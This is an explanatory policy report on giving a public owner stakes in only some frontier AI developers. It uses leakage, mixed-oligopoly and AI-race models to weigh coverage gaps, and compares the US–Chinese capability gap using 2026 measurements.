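# Coverage gaps when a public owner controls only some frontier AI developers

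## What a public owner controls and which developers it does not

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples. Founders, private investors and other companies own nearly all of these firms, but since 2025 American politicians and some executives have discussed giving the public a share. A public owner is a government, public fund or state agency that holds such shares on the public's behalf.

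A public owner can demand that a firm test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard the model's trained parameters against theft, or hold back a release. Such a demand is an owner-imposed standard, meaning that the owner requires it rather than the law. It binds only firms the owner controls. The share of frontier AI development that a safety requirement binds is its coverage, and the rest is the coverage gap. A model that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous whoever owns its developer, so a strict standard at two firms may do little if four others ignore it.

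### How an owner reaches a firm's safety conduct

An owner with most of the votes in an ordinary American corporation has only indirect control over when the company releases a model. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff run the tests and set the release date. The owner can elect directors who favour strict testing, and those directors can replace a chief executive who will not carry it out.

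A single board seat gives a public owner much less control. A director sees budgets, test results and plans that outsiders do not, and can argue against a release. But the director has one vote among perhaps eight or ten, and owes a legal duty to the company rather than to the shareholder that appointed them.

A company's charter or a shareholder agreement can give one shareholder a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company or abolishing a safety committee. The shareholder can block those decisions but cannot use the veto to make the company act. For example, a shareholder with a veto over releases cannot use it to require the company to hire more testers.

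An investor can also put conditions in its share purchase contract, such as a duty to hand over test results before a launch, and can sue if the firm breaks them. Customers can negotiate similar conditions without owning shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War took two-thirds or more of its AI work away from Anthropic after a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's model Claude. Customers can use this bargaining power to seek either fewer or more limits on a model.

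How much of this an owner can do depends on the kind of stake it holds.

| Stake | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Controlling stake | The owner elects a majority of the board and through it sets safety policy. |
| Minority stake | The owner votes and may obtain a board seat, but other shareholders can outvote it. |
| Passive stake | The owner collects dividends and gains in value, and leaves decisions to others. |
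| Golden share | The owner can veto named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it holds. |

Public stakes in U.S. companies, both existing and proposed, take several forms. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of the largest AI firms. OpenAI has floated a 5% stake. The government holds a passive stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. It also took a golden share in U.S. Steel when it approved that company's merger with Nippon Steel. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already holds stakes of some kind in about 20 private companies.

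A public owner's percentage stake in a company may not match its voting power, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founders hold 10 million with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 90 million with one vote each. The founders then cast 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%, with 10% of the shares. A public fund with 50 million ordinary shares would own half the company but cast only 26% of the votes. With 5 million shares, it would cast less than 3%.

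Founders of AI companies use such structures. Before Anthropic listed its shares, Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* named a dual-class structure as one way for the founders to keep voting authority with a smaller financial stake. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 went further. As Fortune described it that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the filing lets a trust elect most of the board and gives a single share, which the co-founders hold through a company, 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. A public fund that bought every share Anthropic sold in its November offering would still control neither the board nor those other votes.

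An owned developer is best defined as a firm in which the public owner has enough votes or vetoes to set safety conduct. Every other firm is an unowned developer, even if the government holds some of its stock. OpenAI would therefore still be an unowned developer after giving the public owner a 5% stake, unless the deal included special rights.

### Ownership and law reach different firms

If a public fund controls a developer, the fund's standard applies wherever the company operates, whether at headquarters, in its London office or in a data centre it rents in the Gulf. A law binds every firm that develops or sells AI in the jurisdiction, whoever owns it, but has little force over work that is done elsewhere and stays there.

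Suppose six developers account for all the compute (the chips and data centres) used in frontier training. Four are American, with 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and two are foreign, with 15% and 10%. An American fund that controls the two largest developers covers 50% of the compute, and an American law on training covers 75%. If the second-largest developer then moves its training abroad, the law's coverage falls to 55%, while the fund's stays at 50%. Counting models or spending instead of compute would change all of these figures, so any coverage figure has to be given with its measure.

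In the summer of 2026, the US government twice held back models without owning a share in their developers. Export controls, the first on an AI model rather than on hardware, kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for most of June, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Late that month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against releasing the model without approval. If officials can stop a launch by order or informal request, a public owner needs another reason to want votes. One possible reason is that a board can decide matters beyond releases, such as how much a firm spends on safety research and who leads that work.

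### Four groups of developers outside the owner's reach

The developers that a public owner may not control fall into four groups, each with a different obstacle. One company can belong to two or three of these groups.

Of the developers a public owner does not control, domestic rivals are the easiest to reach. If the US government controlled only OpenAI, Anthropic would be the obvious example. The government faces no physical or diplomatic barrier to controlling such firms. They remain outside its control because they have not offered it shares and no law has transferred them to public ownership. Congress could pass such a law or bind the firms through ordinary regulation.

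Congress cannot order foreign developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China or Mistral AI in France, to hand over stock. An American fund could try to buy into Mistral, though French authorities can block foreign purchases in sensitive technology. The fund has no realistic way to gain control of a leading Chinese developer.

A public owner that took control of an open-weight publisher could prevent the next release but could not recall the copies already on other people's machines. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral all publish such models, and OpenAI released two under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model can also train away its refusals, and owning the publisher gives no authority over that person.

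A public fund cannot buy shares in an AI developer that is a division of a larger company; it has to buy shares in the parent. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta run their own AI groups, and xAI has become a division of the rocket company SpaceX. A 5% stake in Alphabet would mostly be a stake in its search and advertising business. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that the industry's high valuations would force the government to spend more for a meaningful stake. A public owner also has the most bargaining power when a company needs capital. Intel accepted the government as a shareholder because it needed capital and had little room to negotiate, according to The Next Web, but a division funded by its parent's profits can refuse an investor's conditions.

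### The talks of 2026 on voluntary stakes

Partial coverage became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI offered equity and its rivals did not. Altman had first raised the idea of a government stake with President Donald Trump in 2025, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper. The company's page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In June, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* first reported the talks about government stakes, citing three unnamed people.

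Trump took up the idea at once. He told reporters on Air Force One on 5 June that public stakes could make Americans partners in the AI revolution, and that this "would be a beautiful thing". Industry supporters of the plan had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the equity to seed Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American households, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. They had settled nothing, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly.

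On 2 July the Financial Times reported that the proposed stake in OpenAI was 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from the company's March funding round. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware. A person familiar with the talks called them "very preliminary" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, whereas the Intel stake had rested on an existing law.

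Anthropic's position is less clear than some headlines suggested. NOTUS reported in June that the company was not discussing equity with the administration. On the day of the Financial Times story, Freifeld and Alper of Reuters quoted an unnamed source who said the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment.

The plan as reported was a way to share money. Axios, Tom's Hardware and The Next Web describe dividends, household accounts and donated shares, but none mentions a vote or a veto over safety. Rinehart expects no normal dividends from these firms "for a very long time", so even the money may be slow to arrive. A purely financial stake could also weaken oversight. Axios pointed out that the government would acquire a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. With a $42.6 billion stake, the government would lose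 money if a delay hurt the share price, so officials would have one more reason to allow the release of a model they had doubts about.

No agreed stake appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the debate over public ownership continues. In a 30 October opinion piece, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued for taking it out of the hands of "oligarchs". Anthropic's stock market listing in November has made it harder to gain influence over one of the most important developers by buying a stake.

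### Would owned firms lead or fall behind?

Supporters of public stakes expect the government to use them. Sanders argues that voting shares and board seats would let it "block decisions that hurt our citizens" at the owned firms. The larger hope is that these firms would set the standard for other developers, because customers would come to expect the same tests everywhere and legislators would see that a leading company can run them and still compete. An improvement that spreads to uncovered developers in this way is a positive spillover.

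Some opponents unintentionally support this hope. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, complained to Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that firms with government backing could gain an edge in public contracts, and that private buyers might choose a supplier for its White House connections. If they are right, the owned firm would not lose customers through its ties to the state, and rivals might gain by matching its conduct. Rivals might equally lobby for the government to take a stake in them too, and leave their safety practices unchanged.

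The opposing view is that owned firms will lose ground to firms that ignore the standard. The American Action Forum expects government shareholders to slow innovation, and it describes a market in which products routinely overtake one another, so a developer can lose its lead through a few months' delay. Similarly, according to Research & Development World, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told Trump in May 2026 that a planned 90-day government review of new models would slow American laboratories against China, and he called off the signing hours beforehand. Lichtenberg reports that the order Trump signed on 2 June calls for companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks were arguing against a rule for all American developers. Their argument is stronger against a standard that binds only one or two, because domestic rivals would then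 gain as well as Chinese ones. Leakage occurs if risky work grows at the uncovered firms because the covered ones hold back.

Extending ownership to every American developer would remove the domestic part of that problem but strengthen another objection. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that a government with directors on every board could steer the whole industry. It points to the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The coordination it fears is close to what an advocate of a common safety standard wants.

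Much of the disagreement between the two camps depends on what the standard demands. A two-week test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is a small burden, so a rival could adopt it without losing its place. An order to stop training larger models is a much greater burden, and a rival that doesn't copy it wins customers from the developer that stopped.

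## How restraint at one developer shifts activity to its rivals

When a public owner makes one developer hold back, its customers still want what the firm no longer sells them, and some of them will get it from a rival. The leakage rate measures how much of the risky activity moves:

Leakage rate = increase in risky activity at uncovered firms ÷ reduction in risky activity at covered firms

If an owned developer cuts its risky activity by 100 units and its rivals together add 40, the leakage rate is 40% and total risky activity falls by 60 units. At a leakage rate of 100% the total does not change, and above 100% it rises.

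The leakage rate comes from climate policy, where economists feared that factories outside a carbon tax would expand as the taxed ones shrank. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, worked out what determines this rate within a single industry when a regulator's rule covers only some of the firms. A public fund that controls one of several AI developers is in much the same position as that regulator, and a simplified version of Ritz's model shows the mechanism in a few lines of algebra.

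### A market with three developers

Suppose n firms sell the same product and each decides how much to sell. The price is P = a − Q, where Q is the total quantity and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs c to supply. Economists call this Cournot competition. A firm earns P − c by selling one more unit but lowers the price of all its others, so it stops expanding when its quantity q equals P − c. If all the firms are alike, each sells (a − c)/(n + 1).

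Now a public owner imposes a safety standard on k of the n firms, and complying costs them D per unit. Their rule becomes q = P − c − D, while the others still follow q = P − c. Adding up the rules for all n firms shows that total sales fall by kD/(n + 1), so the price rises by the same amount. Each uncovered firm then sells kD/(n + 1) more. Each covered firm also gets the higher price but pays D per unit, so its sales fall by (n − k + 1)D/(n + 1).

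Write m for the number of uncovered firms, n − k. Together they add mkD/(n + 1), and the covered firms together cut k(m + 1)D/(n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

Leakage rate = m/(m + 1)

When covered firms cut back, the share of that activity their rivals replace depends only on how many firms the standard leaves out, not on the standard's cost or the size of the market. One uncovered rival replaces half, two replace 67%, and nine replace 90%.

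In a worked example with three firms, a = 100 and the unit cost is 10. Each firm sells 22.5 units at a price of 32.5. The safety standard costs 12 per unit.

| Firms covered | Sales of each covered firm | Sales of each uncovered firm | Total sales | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.5 | 67.5 | – |
| One | 13.5 | 25.5 | 64.5 | 67% |
| Two | 16.5 | 28.5 | 61.5 | 50% |
| Three | 19.5 | – | 58.5 | 0% |

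When the standard covers one firm, that firm sells 9 fewer units, its two rivals each sell 3 more, and the market shrinks by only 3. Profits change proportionally more than sales because a firm's profit in this model is the square of its quantity. The covered firm's profit falls from 506 to 182, while each rival's rises from 506 to 650. The covered firm would earn 272 if a second firm had to meet the standard and 380 if all three did. A developer under public control therefore has a commercial reason to lobby for a law that binds its competitors, and they have a reason to resist it.

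The high rates don't depend on the three firms being identical. Ritz allows firms' costs to differ and the demand curve to bend, and finds that output leakage is at least half whenever the curve is straight or bows outward. Leakage tends to be higher still if firms compete on price or pursue market share. It can be much lower if their products differ strongly.

### Safer output as well as less of it

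So far the covered firm has reduced risk only by selling less, but testing a model and guarding its parameters are meant to make each unit of use less dangerous. Suppose each unit carries one unit of risk, and the standard halves that at the covered firm. Total risk was 67.5 before the standard. The covered firm's 13.5 units now contribute 6.75, and its rivals contribute 51, for a total of 57.75. Risk has fallen by 14%, even though two-thirds of the lost sales went to firms whose risk per unit did not change.

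The leakage rate for risk is also lower than the rate for sales. The covered firm cut its own risk by 15.75 and its rivals added 6, so rivals offset 38% of the reduction. Ritz separates the same influences on carbon leakage: how dirty the outside firms are compared with the inside ones, how much output moves, and how much cleaner the inside firms become.

The policy can increase total risk if the rivals' product is risky enough. If the standard only reduces the covered firm's sales, total risk rises when the rivals' product is more than 1.5 times as risky per unit as the covered firm's was, because rivals sell 6 more units for every 9 the covered firm loses. If the standard also halves the covered firm's risk per unit, the rivals' product has to be more than 2.6 times as risky for total risk to rise. An owner that starts with the market's most careful developer is closer to these thresholds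 than one that starts with the most careless.

A public owner can also avoid leakage by paying for the standard out of profits instead of letting the firm shrink. If the covered firm keeps selling 22.5 units at half the risk, its rivals each stay at 22.5 units and total risk falls to 56.25. Total risk would fall further if the firm expanded. Each extra unit the firm sells displaces two-thirds of a unit of its rivals' sales, so expansion lowers total risk as long as its product is less than two-thirds as risky as theirs. The firm would earn 236 by holding its sales steady, more than the 182 it earns after shrinking, because rivals that expect it to keep its volume do not expand.

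The covered firm's commitment to its sales level is hard to make credible, because once the rivals have settled on 22.5 units each, the firm could earn 272 by quietly cutting its own sales to 16.5. A government that cares about safety might keep that commitment, but a private owner would be tempted to make the cut, and so would a fund that bought its shares to pay household dividends.

### Where AI departs from the model

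Some safety measures, such as software that checks each answer before the user sees it, add a cost for every unit sold. But a test for biological-weapons knowledge costs about the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million then use the AI model. A one-off cost does not change how much the firm wants to sell, so in the economic model it shifts no activity to rivals unless it drives the firm out of the market. The delay that testing causes is more serious than the expense, but a model of quantities does not account for it.

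Real AI products also differ from one another, which lowers leakage because a company that has built its software around one developer's model may not switch over a small change in price. Customers' willingness to pay for safety lowers leakage too. If buyers will pay 5 more per unit for the owned firm's tested product, only 7 of the 12 counts as a disadvantage, and if they will pay more than 12, the owned firm takes business from its rivals.

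Limits on chip supply can either reduce or increase this shift. In the model, a rival can always expand at a constant cost, but an AI developer with no spare computing capacity cannot quickly take on many new customers. However, the capacity that the owned firm stops renting becomes available to others. Ritz describes a similar effect for carbon, in which regulated firms burn less fuel, fuel gets cheaper, and unregulated firms may turn to dirtier production. If the supply of chips is fixed for a year and every chip is bought, all the compute that an owned developer gives up goes to someone else, and the leakage rate for compute is 100%.

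New firms entering the market would also increase leakage. The model keeps the number of firms fixed, but if newcomers could enter freely, they would do so until the price only just covered their costs. Restraint at one firm wouldn't change that price, so total sales would return to their original level and leakage would again reach 100%. This is unlikely at the very top of the market over a year or two, because training a frontier model is expensive, but it is more likely for products slightly behind the frontier.

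The most important assumption is that risk grows in proportion to sales. This is reasonable for everyday harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, but not for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because a single user may be enough and the danger exists from the day the developer trains or releases the model. Harms of that kind depend more on which developer builds such a model first and how carefully it works, so it is better to analyze them as the result of a race than of a market. Economists have studied public firms in both settings.

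### A public firm among private ones

A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few powerful firms, at least one of which has a goal other than profit. Usually, a state-owned firm pursuing social welfare competes with private firms pursuing profit. Poyago-Theotoky's *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* traces the study of such markets to a 1966 article by Merrill and Schneider, who saw a public firm as an alternative to regulating private ones. Private oligopolists sell too little to keep the price up, and a public competitor can make up the shortfall.

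De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, found that whether a public firm does best by pursuing welfare directly depends on how many private rivals it has. Welfare here is what the product is worth to buyers minus what it costs to make. In a version of their model with a = 100, each additional unit costs a firm more to produce, so its tenth unit costs 10 and its thirtieth costs 30.

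With two private rivals, the public firm expands until the price equals the cost of its last unit. It sells 33.3 units and each rival sells 16.7. Welfare is 3,611, slightly higher than the 3,600 that three profit-seeking firms would produce. With three private rivals, welfare is 3,878 if the public firm pursues welfare and 3,889 if all four firms pursue profit. The public firm's last units now cost 29 each, while its rivals could have made them for 14, and this waste outweighs the benefit of a lower price. This illustrates De Fraja and Delbono's best-known result, that with enough private firms in the market, a public firm does more for welfare by maximizing profit.

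The result depends on timing. According to Poyago-Theotoky's survey, welfare is higher with the public firm than without it if that firm can commit to its quantity before the others choose theirs. This resembles the credibility problem above, in that an owner gains a good deal if it can announce a policy and rivals believe it.

Most of the government stakes under discussion in Washington would leave private shareholders with a majority of the company. Matsumura (1998), in *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, studied a firm owned jointly by the government and private shareholders that faces one private competitor. The firm maximises a weighted average, θ × welfare + (1 − θ) × its own profit, where θ rises with the government's shareholding. Matsumura found that neither full privatisation nor full nationalisation is the best choice. A partly private firm produces somewhat less than a fully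 public one, which leaves more of the market to a competitor that can make the next unit more cheaply.

For AI, the weakest step is inferring θ from shareholdings. Control depends on votes and vetoes, so a 5% stake in OpenAI could leave θ near zero, while a golden share could make it large for a few decisions.

#### Adding safety to the public firm's aims

Suppose next that each unit sold by any firm does 12 worth of harm to third parties. Unit cost is again constant at 10, and there are one public firm and two private ones. A public firm that ignores the harm sells until the price falls to 10. Total sales reach 90, and the private firms can't make money. A public firm that counts the harm stops when the price is 22. It cuts its own sales from 90 to 54, the private firms sell 12 each, and total sales are 78. The private firms have replaced 24 of the 36 units the public firm gave up, so leakage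 is again 67%. It is unchanged because the private firms respond to how much the public firm sells, whatever its motive.

Total sales of 78 are higher than the 67.5 that three private firms would sell. A public owner that weighs the benefit to users against the harm to others can therefore lead to more total risky activity than private owners would, because private firms already restrict supply to keep prices high. Poyago-Theotoky reports a similar finding from Wang and Wang, who compared a polluting market of two private firms with a mixed market, in which one firm was public. Environmental damage and welfare were both higher in the mixed market when the products were more dissimilar.

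The public firm sells less as the harm per unit rises, and at a harm of 30 it leaves the market, leaving the two private firms to sell 60 units between them. At a harm of 50, the best total would be 40, but the private firms still sell 60. The public firm has no sales left to cut, so the owner's only remaining option is to keep it in business with a safer product that displaces the private firms' products.

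Pollution studies also bear on how large the public share should be. Poyago-Theotoky describes work by Pal and Saha in which environmental damage does not rise or fall steadily as the government sells its shares, and a partly private firm is best. Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón found that when emissions are already taxed, privatising the public firm makes sense only if there are many private firms. Both results assume that the government can also tax the harm wherever it occurs, whereas a fund that can only vote its shares has less power to limit it.

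#### Public firms in research races

When firms compete to invent something rather than to sell it, a public firm can lead its rivals to do less rather than more. In a patent race the winner takes the whole reward, so private firms spend more on research than is good for society. Delbono and Denicolò modelled such a race with a public firm in 1993 and found, according to Poyago-Theotoky's summary, that every firm invests less and welfare rises. The private firms slow down because a competitor that is not pursuing the reward gives them less reason to hurry.

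Quantities in the market above are what economists call strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces less, the others produce more. Research efforts in this race are strategic complements, so when one firm does less research, the others also do less. Much of the disagreement over owner-imposed standards is about which description fits AI better.

Delbono and Denicolò assumed patents strong enough to prevent imitation, but AI developers imitate each other quickly. Where copying is easy, firms tend to spend too little on research because they would rather wait and copy. In Poyago-Theotoky's 1998 model, the public firm does the research that others avoid. In AI this could mean safety research, which competitors readily use but are less willing to fund.

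### Races in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a powerful AI system. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

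When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, it adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

as long as this is below 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A high μ means more, since a team that depends mostly on skill gains little from carelessness.

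Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability and in which they know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

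In every column, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

In all these cases every team chooses its safety level freely, but the same rules can be applied when a public owner fixes one team's safety at 1. Suppose there are two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with e = 1. Without the owner's intervention, both choose 0.5 and disaster strikes half the time. With it, the free team's best choice rises to about 0.82, because it can compete with so careful an opponent without cutting safety much. The chance of disaster falls to 12%, and the owned team still wins one race in three. With three teams, the two free ones are still racing each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.33 to 0.48. The chance of disaster falls from 67% to about 50%,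 and the owned team wins only 4% of the time.

Restraint can raise the chance of disaster when everyone knows who is ahead. Suppose the owned team leads its one rival by 0.6. Left to itself, it would choose a safety level of 0.6, just high enough that the rival could overtake only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster would be 40%. If the owner insists on a level of 1, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. With a lead of only 0.2, the same order helps. The leader would have chosen a level of 0.2, but the rival can now win at just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster drops from 80% to 20%. The order does harm when the lead is long because the leader would already have used that lead to take precautions, and demanding more than the lead allows lets a less careful rival win.

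The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that there is one finish line, that whether disaster happens depends only on the winner, and that each team makes a single choice. Its numbers are useful for comparing situations but are not forecasts.

#### A rival that is behind but still has a chance

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states competing over time to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level from one to three, which may rise by one in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster, but at level three the technology is safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster, where e is between 0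 and 1. An endless stalemate is less bad for each state than losing.

A one-period simplification shows what drives the player who is behind. Suppose deploying now gives it a chance w of winning and a chance d of disaster, and that otherwise the leader wins. Giving up yields −e. Deploying yields −d − (1 − w − d)e, which is better if

e > d/(w + d)

With a 10% risk of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the laggard gambles once enmity exceeds 0.25. With a 2% chance of winning, it holds back unless enmity exceeds 0.83. The dangerous competitor is losing, hates to lose and still has a reasonable chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such a laggard cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up, because it can then match its old performance with a version of its system that it understands. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it stays out until it catches up, and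 the risk rises when it enters.

The gap between firms therefore matters as much to a public owner as the standard does. If the owned developer is so far ahead that its nearest rival has given up, slowing the leader may bring the rival back within reach and tempt it to gamble. If the rival is already close and desperate, letting it draw level may make it less willing to gamble. If the owned developer is the desperate laggard, the standard takes the most dangerous developer out of the race. The leader may then slow down too, since in the model a leader sometimes rushes to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

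A company that loses a round can sell to different customers or be bought, so its e may be lower than that of a state in an arms race. But e may be higher for founders who believe that whoever builds advanced AI first will control the future.

### Whether rivals become safer or more careless

The output model held the rivals' risk per unit fixed, but it may change for the reasons given in the race models. In the three-firm example, the standard reduced total risk from 67.5 units to 57.75, of which 6.75 came from the covered firm and 51 from its rivals. If the rivals' risk per unit rises by 19%, the whole benefit disappears. If it falls by 10%, total risk drops further, to 52.65. Because the rivals carry out most of the activity, a small change in their care can outweigh a large improvement at the covered firm.

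*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced against an opponent and chose between Safe development and faster Unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern.

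Both findings favour restraint at a leading firm. A rival that copies its opponent's last move will answer Safe with Safe, and a rival that is catching up has less need to gamble. But an opponent in a laboratory experiment can see each choice as it happens, while a developer often learns about a competitor's safety work months later or never. A rival can only reciprocate restraint it knows about, so an owner that wants reciprocity should make the owned firm publish what it tests and what it holds back. Openness about safety is useful, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that openness about capability can let a rival work out exactly how much it must cut safety to win.

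In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. A market in which several developers can be profitable is less decisive than a race for military dominance, so an owner-imposed standard is more likely to make competitors cautious in such a market than in a military race.

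Giving rivals better safety methods will often lower their risk without relying on their goodwill. But a firm may respond to a safety improvement by moving faster, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this effect, called risk compensation, can weaken or even reverse the benefit of the improvement when competitors have so far avoided the riskiest technology, because the improvement makes that technology just safe enough to try. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model of the trade-off between safety and performance, suggests that the effect is probably weaker for companies already working near the limit of what they can build, since they have little extra performance to gain. For an owned developer, sharing a method that makes today's products safer therefore carries less of this risk than sharing a partial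 fix for a system nobody has yet dared to release.

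## Foreign developers, open-weight models and relocation

Congress can bring domestic rivals within a public owner's reach, but not Chinese laboratories or copies of a published model. Some American founders may also try to take their work abroad. How much any of this weakens the owner's safety standard depends largely on how far behind foreign developers are.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

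The overall gap is about six months, according to the most detailed recent measurement. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of four months.

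CAISI tested the models on tasks in software, science, mathematics and hacking. It used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On the resulting scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points better has a 91% chance. The gap in months is the time between the releases of an American and a Chinese model of similar ability.

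Other measurements compare different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

| Source and date | Comparison | Gap |
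|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, overall | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
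| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |

Part of the spread comes from how analysts count months. Suppose the leading American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 104 in September. The gap could be counted as eight months, from the American model it beats, or two months, from the one it still trails. A straight line through the American scores reaches 104 in mid-March, which gives a gap of about five and a half months. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines for this reason. The choice also affects Epoch AI's four-month gap for open-weight models, which corresponds to 8 index points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months.

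Gaps in percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These figures depend on how hard the tests are. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 96.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

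Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, announced in mid-August 2026, came close to the American frontier in hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) on its own, and restricted access to it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it built 50 exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

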